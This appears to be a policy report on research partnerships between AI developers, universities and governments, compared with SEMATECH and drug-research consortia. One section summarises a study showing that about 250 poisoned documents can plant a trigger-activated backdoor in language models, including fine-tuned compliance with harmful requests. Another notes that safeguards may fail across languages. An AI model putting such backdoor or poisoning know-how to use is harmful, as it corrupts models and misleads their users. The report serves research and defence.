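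The centre promises companies "direct influence on research direction" and says that strategic members work with faculty to define major projects around the members' most pressing problems. Under Stanford's policy, however, the faculty choose the topics and the participants. Both can be true if a company describes its problem and a professor decides whether to study it. For example, Torc could suggest research on how a lorry's software handles fog, but it couldn't order a fog detector by a deadline. Still, a professor who hopes that the company will renew its membership has a reason to choose the topic it suggests.

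Stanford University's *Guidelines* limit member companies' influence by pooling membership fees and barring a company from directing its fee to a particular researcher. A member that pays extra may ask for the money to support a named professor, but still gets no plan of work or deliverables. A company that wants those must sign a sponsored research agreement, which Stanford says typically also gives it the first right to license any inventions or software.

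Virginia Tech sets a similar limit but lets a member ask researchers to include its products in their work. An AI developer could use a clause like that to get its model into a university's experiments without deciding how the researchers test it.

Members get no special rights to results, and the Stanford centre releases its software as open source, so Torc's rivals would get any findings about fog at the same time as Torc. Stanford reserves these programmes for pre-competitive research, meaning research whose results rivals are willing to share. This rule makes it hard to justify the fee as a purchase of technology. A member's main advantage over its rivals is contact with the researchers, including the chance to hire them.

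Openness also limits what a company can bring. Stanford's policy rejects confidentiality agreements when someone without access to the secret data could not participate fully in the important intellectual work. A company could perhaps share some confidential background about its lorries. But if the research were about an unreleased language model or its users' private conversations, a student who had not signed the agreement would have almost nothing to study. An AI developer would probably need a different contract for such research.

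Member companies cooperate most closely with the programme by sending visiting scholars to work alongside the faculty. These scholars may do research in the programme's general area but may not carry out a defined project for their employer. This is joint research, though the company can't be sure it will lead to anything it can use.

Google has a closer relationship with another part of the university, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In the institute's *HAI Founding Members Program*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes "customizable, project-based collaborations" that involve Google staff.

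### OpenAI's agreement with NASK

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced a research agreement with NASK, a Polish public research institute that specialises in computer networks and security. NASK's AI security research centre, which acts as Poland's AI safety institute, will do the Polish side of the work. NASK announced the centre in December 2024, according to the OECD.

The partners plan to assess new models, look for weaknesses and improve safeguards. The News International's *OpenAI partners with Poland’s NASK to strengthen AI safety* also mentions detecting AI-generated content and problems that arise when people use a model in different languages. NASK could be especially useful with the language problems. Its director, Radosław Nielek, says a model may react differently to similar instructions in Polish and English. If a safeguard blocked a request for a fraudulent email in English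 but allowed it in Polish, OpenAI's English-speaking staff might never notice.

Neither NASK nor OpenAI has publicly committed to a particular task. Reuters reports that they "will explore ways" to do these things. They could keep that promise without building anything. Spider's Web's *OpenAI prosi Polaków o pomoc. Pomożemy kontrolować sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that they have not disclosed the budget, the detailed timetable or the rules on access to future models. NASK gets no power to regulate OpenAI or approve its releases. The unpublished full agreement may contain firmer promises, but outsiders can't hold either side to them. The British government's memorandum with Google DeepMind is public, though it isn't legally binding.

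NASK and OpenAI had already worked together, which is the best reason to expect results. In July, NASK and its computer emergency team, CERT Polska, got access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI offers to selected security organisations. CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to find six flaws in RouterOS, the software in MikroTik's network devices. An attacker could have combined some of these flaws to take over a device without logging in. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska checked that they worked.

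The team used a tool supplied by OpenAI to find, repair and recheck flaws in MikroTik's product. For the new agreement to improve AI safeguards, NASK would have to find failures in OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI would have to give it enough access to do so.

### The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which studies threats both to and from AI, has a wider range of partners. The British government announced it at a NATO conference in November 2024 with £8.2 million from a national security fund, according to LASR (2024). The government hoped this initial investment would attract money from industry.

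LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes how the partners divide the work. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, does research for national security. Oxford studies AI security, supply chains and national preparedness. Queen's University Belfast helps companies and academics develop and demonstrate security technology together. The government works with companies to turn research into tools, and Plexal, an innovation company, recruits the companies.

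Some of the money funds doctoral students rather than projects. The University of Oxford planned to support ten in the first intake, across five departments. Funding a student commits the university to several years of research, but the research can change direction when a new kind of attack appears. The laboratory currently advertises no doctoral places.

Its programmes for companies are much shorter. The first, LASR Validate, connected six small British firms with researchers, officials and larger companies in 2025. One of the firms, eCora, runs software in a sealed container so that neither users nor hackers can look inside, and another, Fendr, monitors what people enter into AI tools to stop leaks of confidential data (LASR, 2024). Most of the firms seem to have arrived with a product and used the programme to test their assumptions about it and meet possible customers. LASR says the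 programme showed the value of supporting small firms, but gives no measure of whether anything became more secure.

The equipment maker Cisco later became the laboratory's first technology partner. Plexal and Cisco invited small firms to spend ten weeks building and testing ways to protect AI agents and the systems they rely on, with funding, mentoring and tools. This is closer to joint development than Validate is, because the firms were to make something new with the partners' help. The two companies announced a further call in LASR's *Plexal and Cisco call on UK SMEs to secure AI supply chain* (2025).

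Collins, in *UK Government reveals all on its new bid to boost AI Security*, reports that the laboratory aims to commercialise promising research. This approach suits tools that a bank or hospital would buy to protect itself. But none of the laboratory's main partners is an AI developer, so it has no direct way to get a safeguard into a widely used model.

### A joint experiment on poisoned training data

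In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich published an experiment on data poisoning that required technical work from several of them. In data poisoning, someone plants harmful material in a model's training text. Developers collect much of this text from the public web, where almost anyone can write. The planted text can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can easily miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

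In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker might need only a fixed number of documents to poison a model, regardless of how much data it trains on. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the attack would become less practical as models grew, because larger models usually train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents.

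The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and gave some of the smaller models half or twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

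With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, even though those documents made up a much smaller share of the largest model's training text:

| Parameters in the model | Usual training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | about 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

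The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale meant a noticeable breakdown, and with 250 or 500 documents the measure rose by more than 200 for every model size. They saw no successful attack with 100 documents, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250.

The study found that 250 documents were enough to poison the largest model. If attackers needed 0.1% of the training text, they would have to use about 155,000 documents of the same length, over 600 times as many. A developer therefore can't rely on the volume of clean text to dilute an attack, and would have to find 250 bad documents among the equivalent of 155 million.

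Two further sets of experiments supported the result. In the first, the team continued training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and gave it a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. In the second, the team fine-tuned two models, giving finished models some extra training, so that they would comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. In both, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the fine-tuning tests, this held even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

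### Limits of the poisoning study

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger training sets give an attacker more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays about the same. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are probably far larger. The pattern was so steady across the four sizes tested that a sudden change just above 13 billion would be surprising, but applying it to far larger models is still an extrapolation.

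Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to produce and a fairly harmless one. An attacker who wanted an AI agent to steal files in one particular situation might need many more documents. The study did not test this, or whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that developers do afterwards. Continued training on clean text did slowly weaken the German backdoor. The researchers point out that they never demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product.

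They withheld their code and data to avoid helping attackers, but decided that publishing the finding would help defenders more than attackers. They argue that the attacker has to move first, after which the defender can inspect both the data and the model. This argument is persuasive if defenders know what to look for. The study mostly shows that defenders need better methods for finding small amounts of poisoned data, and it doesn't provide any.

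### Who did what

The paper's credits show an unusually even division of work. Javier Rando, who worked at both Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the main experiment with advice from two colleagues at Anthropic. Alexandra Souly of AISI did most of the work on Pythia and fine-tuning. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI and Oxford had run the experiments that led to the central idea. Four more Turing researchers helped with design and analysis. Davies and Robert Kirk of AISI led the project.

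Anthropic presumably supplied the computing for the 72 models, since its researchers trained them. Training them would take about 175,000 hours on a modern chip running at 400 trillion calculations a second, by a standard rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for each token. At $2.50 an hour, this would cost roughly $440,000, a lot for most university departments but very little for Anthropic. One year of Nvidia's pledge could pay for more than 100 experiments of this size.

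The public partners also provided computing equipment. The team trained and tested the Pythia models on Baskerville, a supercomputer at the University of Birmingham, and also used Isambard-AI in Bristol. EleutherAI, the non-profit that made Pythia, had published the finished model, its code and saved versions from different stages of training, so the team could resume training halfway through instead of starting again.

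Anthropic did not have to reveal much to take part. The researchers trained new models for the experiment or used models already available to outsiders, so nobody outside the company needed access to Claude or its training data. The finding was also relevant to every developer that trains on web text. A joint study of poisoned documents in Claude's own data would have been more directly useful to Anthropic's customers but much harder to agree on.

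### How often companies and universities publish together

Academic and company researchers write fewer AI papers together than their numbers might suggest. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined AI preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. The number with both academic and company authors was typically 23% to 37% of what would be expected if authors had teamed up at random.

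Random teams are an unrealistic standard. People mostly write with colleagues they see every day, so the ratio would be below one even if nothing kept companies and universities apart. It is more telling that AI research grew rapidly without a comparable increase in mixing between the two. The true level may be somewhat higher than measured, since some papers whose authors' employers were initially unknown turned out to be joint work. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) tried to avoid this kind of problem by taking details directly from papers at two large conferences, because databases omit some articles and affiliations.

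These studies cover AI in general. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses co-authorship to study AI safety, but it focuses mainly on the divide between safety and ethics researchers. It is therefore uncertain how often companies and universities write safety papers together.

### Secrets, hiring and time

Access to unreleased models is probably the hardest thing for a university to get. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government institutes early access to models and safeguards in 2025, but AISI could offer them specialist attackers and a channel to the government in return. A professor usually has less to offer and has a duty to publish. In the poisoning study, the fine-tuning tests used Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Both models were old by late 2025. They were good enough for studying a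 general pattern, but testing them couldn't have shown whether OpenAI's newest safeguards worked.

Even when a university and a company both want openness, if a student found a serious flaw in the company's product, publishing it immediately would alert attackers before the company could fix it. CERT Polska handled this sensibly with MikroTik, which learned of the flaws and released fixes before NASK publicised the work. A university could agree to a similar short delay, with a fixed end date so that the company couldn't use it to suppress an embarrassing result.

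Hiring is harder to regulate. The Stanford centre advertises its students and postdoctoral researchers as a "pipeline" from which members can recruit, and it tells companies that some of its faculty used to work at Anthropic. Stanford's policy rightly forbids its programmes from restricting students' later careers. When a student joins a company after finishing a doctorate, knowledge spreads and the university has done its job. But if a researcher leaves mid-project, the university may lose the only person who understands the code, which delays the work. The company that hired the researcher may even be the one funding the project.

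Joint appointments are one way around this. Rando had links to both Anthropic and ETH Zurich, and Davies and the senior adviser Yarin Gal had links to both AISI and Oxford, so they could bring an employer's resources to a project without giving up their university posts. But someone with two employers has obligations to both, and a finding that embarrasses one may be awkward to publish through the other.

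Academic research is also slow compared with the release of new models, which often arrive only weeks apart. The US nuclear security agency had to move from one version of Claude to another during a pilot that lasted less than a year. A developer that released a model every two months would release 24 in the four years a doctoral student might spend on a thesis, and a thesis about the weaknesses of one model would be out of date by the time the examiners read it.

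Universities are well suited to questions that stay relevant longer. For example, researchers can measure how many documents it takes to poison each new generation of models, and a change in that number would be interesting in itself. A developer that needs a vulnerability fixed before next month's release will usually have to rely on its own engineers, or on an institute whose staff can set other work aside.

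## SEMATECH: rival chip makers and a government share one laboratory

Fourteen American chip makers began lending some of their engineers to a shared laboratory in 1987. Japan had overtaken the United States as the leading producer of chips two years earlier, and the companies hoped to catch up by improving their manufacturing together. They called the laboratory SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", and set it up as a non-profit research corporation. Its members included Intel, IBM, Motorola, AT&T and Texas Instruments. The US government paid about half the cost.

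### Money and staff

The federal government contributed about $100 million a year. The money came through DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, because the department worried about relying on foreign chips for its weapons. Congress required the members to provide at least half of the budget. *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) reports that by the end of 1991 the members had paid in $393 million and DARPA $370 million. It is one of several reviews by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress.

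Each member paid SEMATECH 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year (Irwin and Klenow, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, 1996). A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2% of them, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members also agreed to fund SEMATECH fully for its first four years and to give two years' notice before leaving (GAO, *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities*, 1989). NIST's AI consortium requires only 30 days' notice.

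About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies. They spent 6 to 30 months at the laboratory in Austin, Texas, then took what they learned back to their employers. SEMATECH would not hire them permanently unless their employers agreed, since companies might otherwise have kept their best engineers at home. Executives at several member companies said technology spread most easily through this kind of personal contact.

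Universities and public laboratories had a smaller role. Between 1988 and 1992, SEMATECH spent $56 million, about 6% of its total spending, on 11 research centres and on national laboratories. The Energy Department's Sandia National Laboratories developed a method for analysing the reliability of chip-making machines, and four manufacturers tested the method.

### From making chips to improving machines

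A factory makes hundreds of copies of a chip on one silicon wafer, in more than 100 steps, and can't tell which copies work until the end. The share that work is called the yield. If processing a wafer of 200 chips costs $1,200, each working chip costs $10 at a yield of 60% and $7.50 at a yield of 80%.

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, on a factory where members would learn to run the whole manufacturing process better. AT&T supplied the technology for one memory chip and IBM for another. In March 1989 the factory finished its first complete batch of AT&T's chip, but AT&T considered the technology proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the detailed process data with other members. Only AT&T could have used further improvements to the process, and SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that members would gain nothing from more work on the chip's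 yield.

SEMATECH scaled back this work in 1989, partly because it duplicated what members did in their own factories. An internal study had also found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened those suppliers' survival. By 1991 about 48% of the budget went to outside research, mostly through contracts with equipment and materials suppliers, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992).

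SEMATECH put its biggest effort into lithography, the step that transfers circuit patterns onto a wafer. Japanese companies controlled more than 80% of the market for lithography machines. SEMATECH spent $145 million on lithography over five years, mainly to develop better machines with two American suppliers. It also bought 14 machines from one of the suppliers and placed them in four members' factories to test them in mass production.

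### Why rivals could agree on machines

Chip makers compete on the design of their chips and on how they combine and adjust manufacturing steps, but they buy many of their machines from the same suppliers. A more reliable machine helps every company that buys it, and none has to explain the rest of its process to the others. In its plan for 1993 to 1997, SEMATECH separated shared work from private work in this way, promising generic methods "for members to integrate into their proprietary process flows and products".

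Agreeing on machines also saved the suppliers work. Silicon Valley Group was trying to develop 28 subsystems for a single machine at once because its customers had asked for different modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems, and the top ten became the standard version, which cut nine months from the development time. Because its members had about 80% of American manufacturing capacity, SEMATECH could set a standard that no chip maker could have imposed on its own.

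The members also needed a common way to judge machines, so SEMATECH wrote a program that compared them by purchase price, running costs and effect on yield. At least eight members adopted it, and more than 100 suppliers asked for a copy.

Some of the secrets were less valuable than their owners had thought. GAO reported that once members started to discuss manufacturing problems, many found they had been protecting similar trade secrets. A company can't discover this without talking to its rivals, so companies may keep more secret than they need to.

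### Early access and later release

SEMATECH at first gave its members a head start. A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Members also had exclusive use of SEMATECH's knowledge for two years, after which other American companies could license it for a nominal fee. Without these advantages, a company could have avoided paying dues and waited for the results.

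Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly to the one-year ban, and SEMATECH dropped it in 1991. The ban especially hurt the suppliers SEMATECH was trying to save, because Japan bought 42% of the world's chip-making equipment that year. Members could still order and receive new machines first, which Irwin and Klenow say put them six to nine months ahead, but suppliers could sell to anyone once a product was ready. SEMATECH also ended the exclusive licences.

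The new rules helped the suppliers but gave chip makers less reason to join. Rockwell, a member, pointed out that American suppliers had to compete with Japanese ones, but each advanced machine they sold to a Japanese chip maker reduced the American chip makers' advantage. SEMATECH also discouraged companies from waiting to join by making latecomers pay dues for every year since it began. By 1992 its board had agreed in principle to drop this rule, but hadn't done so because there was no serious applicant.

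GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside SEMATECH. Most said they had stayed out mainly because they could not afford the $1 million minimum. Their companies had generally gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's research, although five of the ten thought it was improving the American industry's position at least moderately. Four said access to information, seminars and technical papers would help them most. Providing that access would have cost SEMATECH very little.

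### The members that left

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing processes for advanced chips to funding equipment companies. Harris and LSI Logic had told GAO that their returns were lower than expected, and that they were more interested in better manufacturing methods than in new machines. Harris was the Defense Department's largest chip supplier in 1991, so the department was funding a programme that its main supplier had chosen to leave.

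By moving to machines, SEMATECH avoided the most sensitive secrets, but the departures show that it also gave up the research some members had joined for.

### What the members gained

Most members thought SEMATECH was worth the money. Of the 13 that answered GAO's questions in 1992, six said they were at least breaking even, and two more had reached that point in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed, and three companies gave no overall answer. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and efficiency, in return for about $17 million a year. These estimates come from the companies themselves, most of which wanted federal funding to continue.

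American yields also improved. In 1986, according to the research company VLSI Research, 60% of chips made by American companies worked, compared with 75% of Japanese ones. By 1991 the figures were 84% and 93%, and VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap. But the gap had peaked at 19 percentage points in 1987 and fallen to 14 in 1988, before SEMATECH had made a complete chip, so about half of the improvement from the peak came too early for SEMATECH's manufacturing research to explain.

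Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits From Collaboration*, examined members' returns more systematically by studying individual projects. This approach can trace a saving to the research that produced it, which industry-wide figures cannot do. However, the study covered only a sample of projects completed by April 1993. The National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) adds that it did not measure the effect on members' own research spending or the benefit to society. A good return for members would not show that public funding was necessary.

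GAO concluded that SEMATECH had shown such a consortium can improve an industry's technology, but was unsure whether others could repeat the result. GAO could not tell how much of the industry's recovery was due to SEMATECH, because the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors.

### Less duplication, or public money in place of private

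Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH membership changed how much companies spent on research. They used the accounts of 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, including six members, and compared members with non-members before and after 1988. They controlled for lasting differences between companies, each company's age and earlier research spending, and conditions that affected the whole industry in a given year.

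They estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending, including dues, by about 1.4% of sales. In 1991, the six companies spent 10.6% of sales on research instead of 12%, saving about $300 million. Their research spending was about 12% lower than it would have been without SEMATECH, and spending across all the companies in the sample was 9% lower. Members' research spending rose as a share of sales after 1988, but by much less than that of non-members.

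Sharing research could produce such a saving. Suppose that each dollar SEMATECH spent spared each of its 14 members 10 cents of their own research. Together they would save $1.40 and pay only 50 cents, because the government paid the rest. Even if they had paid the whole dollar, they would have gained 40 cents, so on this reading they did not need a subsidy. Irwin and Klenow favour this explanation and contrast it with the main economic case for the subsidy, that SEMATECH made companies do more of the research that also benefits their rivals. That would have raised members' total spending by up to $100 million a year.

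A less flattering explanation for the cut is that public money replaced private money. The government paid only about $100 million a year, so even dollar-for-dollar replacement would explain only a third of the estimated cut. But the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for one of Irwin and Klenow's main results runs from about $70 million to $470 million, and at the low end the subsidy could explain the whole cut.

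Companies also chose whether to join, and those that did may have been planning to spend less anyway. The sample left out eight of the 14 original members, including IBM and Motorola. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14, only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

Lower spending does not rule out a public benefit, because members could have cut duplicated work while SEMATECH did more research that helped everyone. *Sematech*, a separate paper by Irwin and Klenow (1996), estimated that most knowledge from making chips stays inside the company but a significant fraction reaches others. The public money may have mattered most at the start, when many experts doubted that rivals could cooperate. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its DARPA funding within a few years, which suggests that members by then thought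 the work was worth funding on their own.

### Which AI safety tools resemble machines

For AI safety, the equivalent of a supplier's machine is a tool that a developer can use without revealing how it trains its models. The table shows whether four kinds of safety technology meet this condition.

| Safety technology | What developers would have to share to build it | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Software for testing a model without seeing it | Technical requirements | A supplier's machine |
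| A standard way to count refusals | Definitions and test procedures | SEMATECH's program for comparing machines |
| A classifier for nuclear or biological misuse | Examples of its mistakes, some from users' conversations | A machine that each factory must adjust |
| Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests | Training data and methods | A private process |

Developers could share a classifier's design and a set of invented prompts, and each could then adjust the classifier using its own traffic. Anthropic's nuclear classifier would suit this approach because the company has offered to share its method with other developers.

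Refusal training would be much harder to develop jointly. If several developers worked on one company's private model, they might repeat SEMATECH's experience with AT&T's chip and improve a model whose details most of them could not see. They could use a public model instead, as in some of the experiments on poisoned training data, but a method that works on a public model may not work on their own models.

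Chip makers also had an established supply industry. An association of 138 American suppliers had a seat on SEMATECH's board. AI developers build much of their safety technology themselves, and they have fewer outside suppliers, such as Scale AI and OpenMined. A similar AI consortium might have to help create suppliers before it could improve their products.

### What changes when the product is safety

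A chip maker that raises its yield keeps much of the benefit, which is why Intel could compare its savings with its dues. Much of the benefit of an AI safeguard goes to the public, so a government might have to pay more than half the cost.

Progress is also easier to measure in chip making than in AI safety, because an electrical test shows which chips work. Unlike chip makers trying to keep out dust, AI developers face people who look for ways around each new safeguard, and the developers may never learn that an attack succeeded. If every developer used the same classifier, one way of disguising harmful content might work against all of them. Sharing a tool for testing classifiers would carry less of this risk than sharing a classifier.

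SEMATECH's rewards for joining would also work badly for AI safety. Members got better machines a year before their rivals, who lost some sales as a result. Withholding a safeguard against biological weapons in the same way would endanger the public. A safety consortium would have to release such a tool at once and reward members in another way, such as by giving them a say in what it develops next. Excluding foreign companies, as SEMATECH did when it turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary, would not make sense either, because a dangerous model can do harm in any country.

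In AI safety, a saving like the one Irwin and Klenow found could mean that fewer flaws are caught. Fourteen companies waste less money if they stop solving the same manufacturing problem separately, but separate teams looking for flaws in AI systems may notice different things. Suppose that five developers' red teams each have an independent 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, and share what they find. At least one will find it 83% of the time. If the developers replaced them with a single team twice as likely to find the flaw, it would do so only 60% of the time. SEMATECH set a minimum for members' dues but not for their own research, and a safety consortium would probably need minimums for both.

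## Drug research: two ways of sharing results between companies and universities

SEMATECH gave its members a head start on new machines but later ended most of that advantage. Two drug research partnerships set opposite rules on ownership from the start. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) works in university laboratories with money from drug companies, charities and governments, and gives away its results without patenting them. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a European programme, lets each partner own what it creates and sets the terms on which the other partners can use it.

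Companies join such partnerships because most drug candidates fail. SCI's *Affordable drugs, faster* quotes Chas Bountra, a former head of biology at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), who puts the failure rate at almost nine in ten and blames a poor understanding of disease. If blocking a certain protein doesn't help patients, every company working on it benefits from learning that early, even if someone else discovers it.

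### How the Structural Genomics Consortium works

Most drugs act by attaching to a protein in the body, and chemists use the protein's three-dimensional structure to see where a molecule might fit. In the early 2000s drug companies were working out these structures separately, and staff at GSK suggested pooling the work. The consortium began in 2003 with $95 million from GSK, the Wellcome Trust (a British medical charity) and Canadian funders, and set up laboratories in Oxford and Toronto.

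The consortium's funders supplied a list of human proteins and asked for 350 structures by mid-2007. In Donner's *A conversation with Aled Edwards*, the consortium's head says it solved 465. It then promised 650 more by 2011 and delivered 692. Edwards says people lose their jobs if the consortium misses its objectives. It hires its own scientists instead of bringing together professors with their own research plans, so it can also choose projects without getting everyone to agree.

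If the first $95 million lasted until mid-2007, each structure cost about $200,000, including setting up the laboratories. Similar programmes around the world spent about $2 billion on more than 13,500 structures between 2000 and 2015, according to *The impact of structural genomics*, or roughly $150,000 each. The consortium's early structures were therefore not especially cheap, though human proteins are often harder to work with than the bacterial proteins some other programmes studied.

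The consortium later started making chemical probes, which are small molecules that block one protein so that researchers can find out what it does. A probe costs over $2 million to make, and the consortium gives it away. In 2013 it sent out more than 1,500 samples.

The Structural Genomics Consortium gives away research materials under a contract, the *SGC Open Science Trust Agreement*. Recipients hold the materials as trustees and must use them in ways that further the consortium's open mission. This presumably stops a recipient from taking a free compound and patenting its uses.

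### Why companies pay for what rivals get free

Companies objected at first that any contribution would help their competitors, and Edwards concedes that this is partly true. A company that pays nothing can use every structure the consortium publishes. Yet nine companies each paid more than €5 million over five years.

Members help choose what the consortium studies. According to UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships*, they can nominate proteins, join projects to make probes, choose people for the board and committees, and send their own scientists to work in the laboratories. Humans have roughly 20,000 kinds of protein, and the 650 structures promised for 2007 to 2011 would cover about 3% of them, so a company that needs a particular structure can't count on someone else to nominate it. A company that doesn't join can still use the results for free, but its rivals will have chosen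 what was studied.

Nominating a protein can reveal which diseases a company is working on. An intermediary can address this by merging the nominations, so that rivals can see which proteins are on the list but not who nominated them. According to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* (de Vrueh and Crommelin, 2017), health charities do something similar in other partnerships by combining and anonymising information before the partners see it. The Structural Genomics Consortium's nomination form at Oxford works in a similar way. The university may publish statistics about the nominations but won't share a nominator's details without consent.

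Members can also learn of results early, because a company scientist working in the laboratory sees them before they appear in a journal. The scientist also sees failed attempts that may never be published. Working in the laboratory is enough to give members a lead, whereas SEMATECH had to forbid suppliers from selling to outsiders to create one.

Edwards says a dollar spent in the consortium gets a company at least ten dollars' worth of research, compared with one dollar's worth if the company spends it on its own research. Most of that comes from the number of members, because if nine companies pay equally, each gets nine dollars of research per dollar, even before charities and governments contribute. But much of the work concerns proteins that other members nominated. If only a fifth of it were useful to a given company, that company would get $1.80 of useful research per dollar, which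 is still a good return but much less than ten dollars.

This works only because the companies don't need to sell the structures. They make their money later, from drugs they design and patent themselves. Lee (2015), in *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, argues that early patents do harm because companies use them to restrict work on discoveries that nobody has yet developed. Lee worked for the consortium, but the worry is easy to understand. If studying a disease required five tools and five companies each patented one, each company would need permission from the other four.

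Public funders have asked Edwards why he needs them if companies see value in the work, while companies have asked why they should pay for basic science. He answers that many academics would refuse to collaborate with a body funded only by drug companies, and that without the companies his scientists would slow down to pursue whatever fascinated them. He also calls access to the companies' chemists priceless. These are good reasons to involve both sides, but they don't establish how much each should pay.

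### What RAND found

The research institute RAND Europe and Canada's Institute on Governance evaluated the consortium in 2014. Jones, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2014) call the evaluation independent in *The Structural Genomics Consortium*, though the consortium commissioned it. By 2013 the consortium had produced 1,195 protein structures, 17 probes and similar compounds, 98 antibodies and 452 papers. It had worked with over 500 scientists, and over 100 of its staff had moved to universities, companies and business schools.

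RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* reports that funders valued the reliability of the research and saw it as a way to explore new areas of science at less risk. A clear majority of the people interviewed welcomed open access. These findings help explain why members stay, but they are weaker evidence on whether the model beats the alternatives, because people who have chosen to fund or work with a partnership are likely to think well of it.

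RAND had more trouble estimating the economic benefit. It put the revenue of products related to the consortium at over 60 million Canadian dollars, but this depended on several assumptions. A spin-off company suggested that better identification of antibodies could save $1 billion in research spending, but the company has a stake in that forecast. Lee suggests a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for the consortium's network, because companies typically budget hundreds of thousands for a single collaboration and the consortium works with over 300 laboratories. At $300,000 each, though, 300 collaborations come to $90 million. Lee's higher figure seems to require counting people who only received a sample, and it also measures the cost of collaborations rather than their value.

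### JQ1, from free compound to clinical trials

The consortium's best-known compound, JQ1, blocks BRD4, a protein that helps switch genes on. In 2009 GSK proposed that the consortium make probes for proteins like BRD4 and give the probes to everyone. Advice from GSK's scientists led to a collaboration on a rare, incurable cancer in which BRD4 plays a part. Within 11 months the researchers had designed JQ1, made it and shown in patients' cells that it could stop the cancer cells behaving like cancer. They published the result in December 2010.

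GSK and Pfizer released their own probes for the same family of proteins. Within about six months, researchers using these compounds had linked the family to leukaemia, multiple myeloma (another blood cancer), septic shock, heart disease and HIV infection. GSK registered the first clinical trial in April 2012. By early 2015 there were 12 trials by six companies, and small firms ran nine of the 12.

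The trials all tested drugs the companies had designed themselves, not JQ1, which was a research tool. *Open Science Meets Stem Cells* reports over 100 patents on other molecules that act on the same protein family, and researchers used JQ1 to develop many of them. One of the small firms, Tensha Therapeutics, announced that Roche would buy it for $115 million, plus up to $420 million more depending on later success. Roche was paying for Tensha's own drug and technology, since JQ1 was still free to anyone, including competitors.

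*Open Access Could Transform Drug Discovery* (2016) compared the papers and patents that followed JQ1 with those for similar compounds that companies had developed in the usual way. More researchers from more disciplines took up JQ1, and more patents followed. This counts against the fear that openness destroys commercial interest. But people from the consortium helped to write the study, and it concerns one compound that may have attracted attention because it was new and worked well. GSK also had its own probe by then, so some of the trials would probably have happened without JQ1. The consortium's other probes are a better guide to the typical effect of openness, and Lee admits that scientists focus disproportionately on the early ones.

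One of the drugs in those first 12 trials, now called pelabresib, later had mixed results in a trial of 430 people with myelofibrosis, a cancer of the bone marrow. All took an existing drug, and half also took pelabresib. According to HealthDay's *Pelabresib Plus Ruxolitinib Improves Underlying Myelofibrosis* (2025), the spleen shrank by at least 35% in 65.9% of the patients on pelabresib and 35.2% of the others. Symptoms improved by half in 52.3% of those on pelabresib and 46.3% of the others, but this difference was too small to count as a success.

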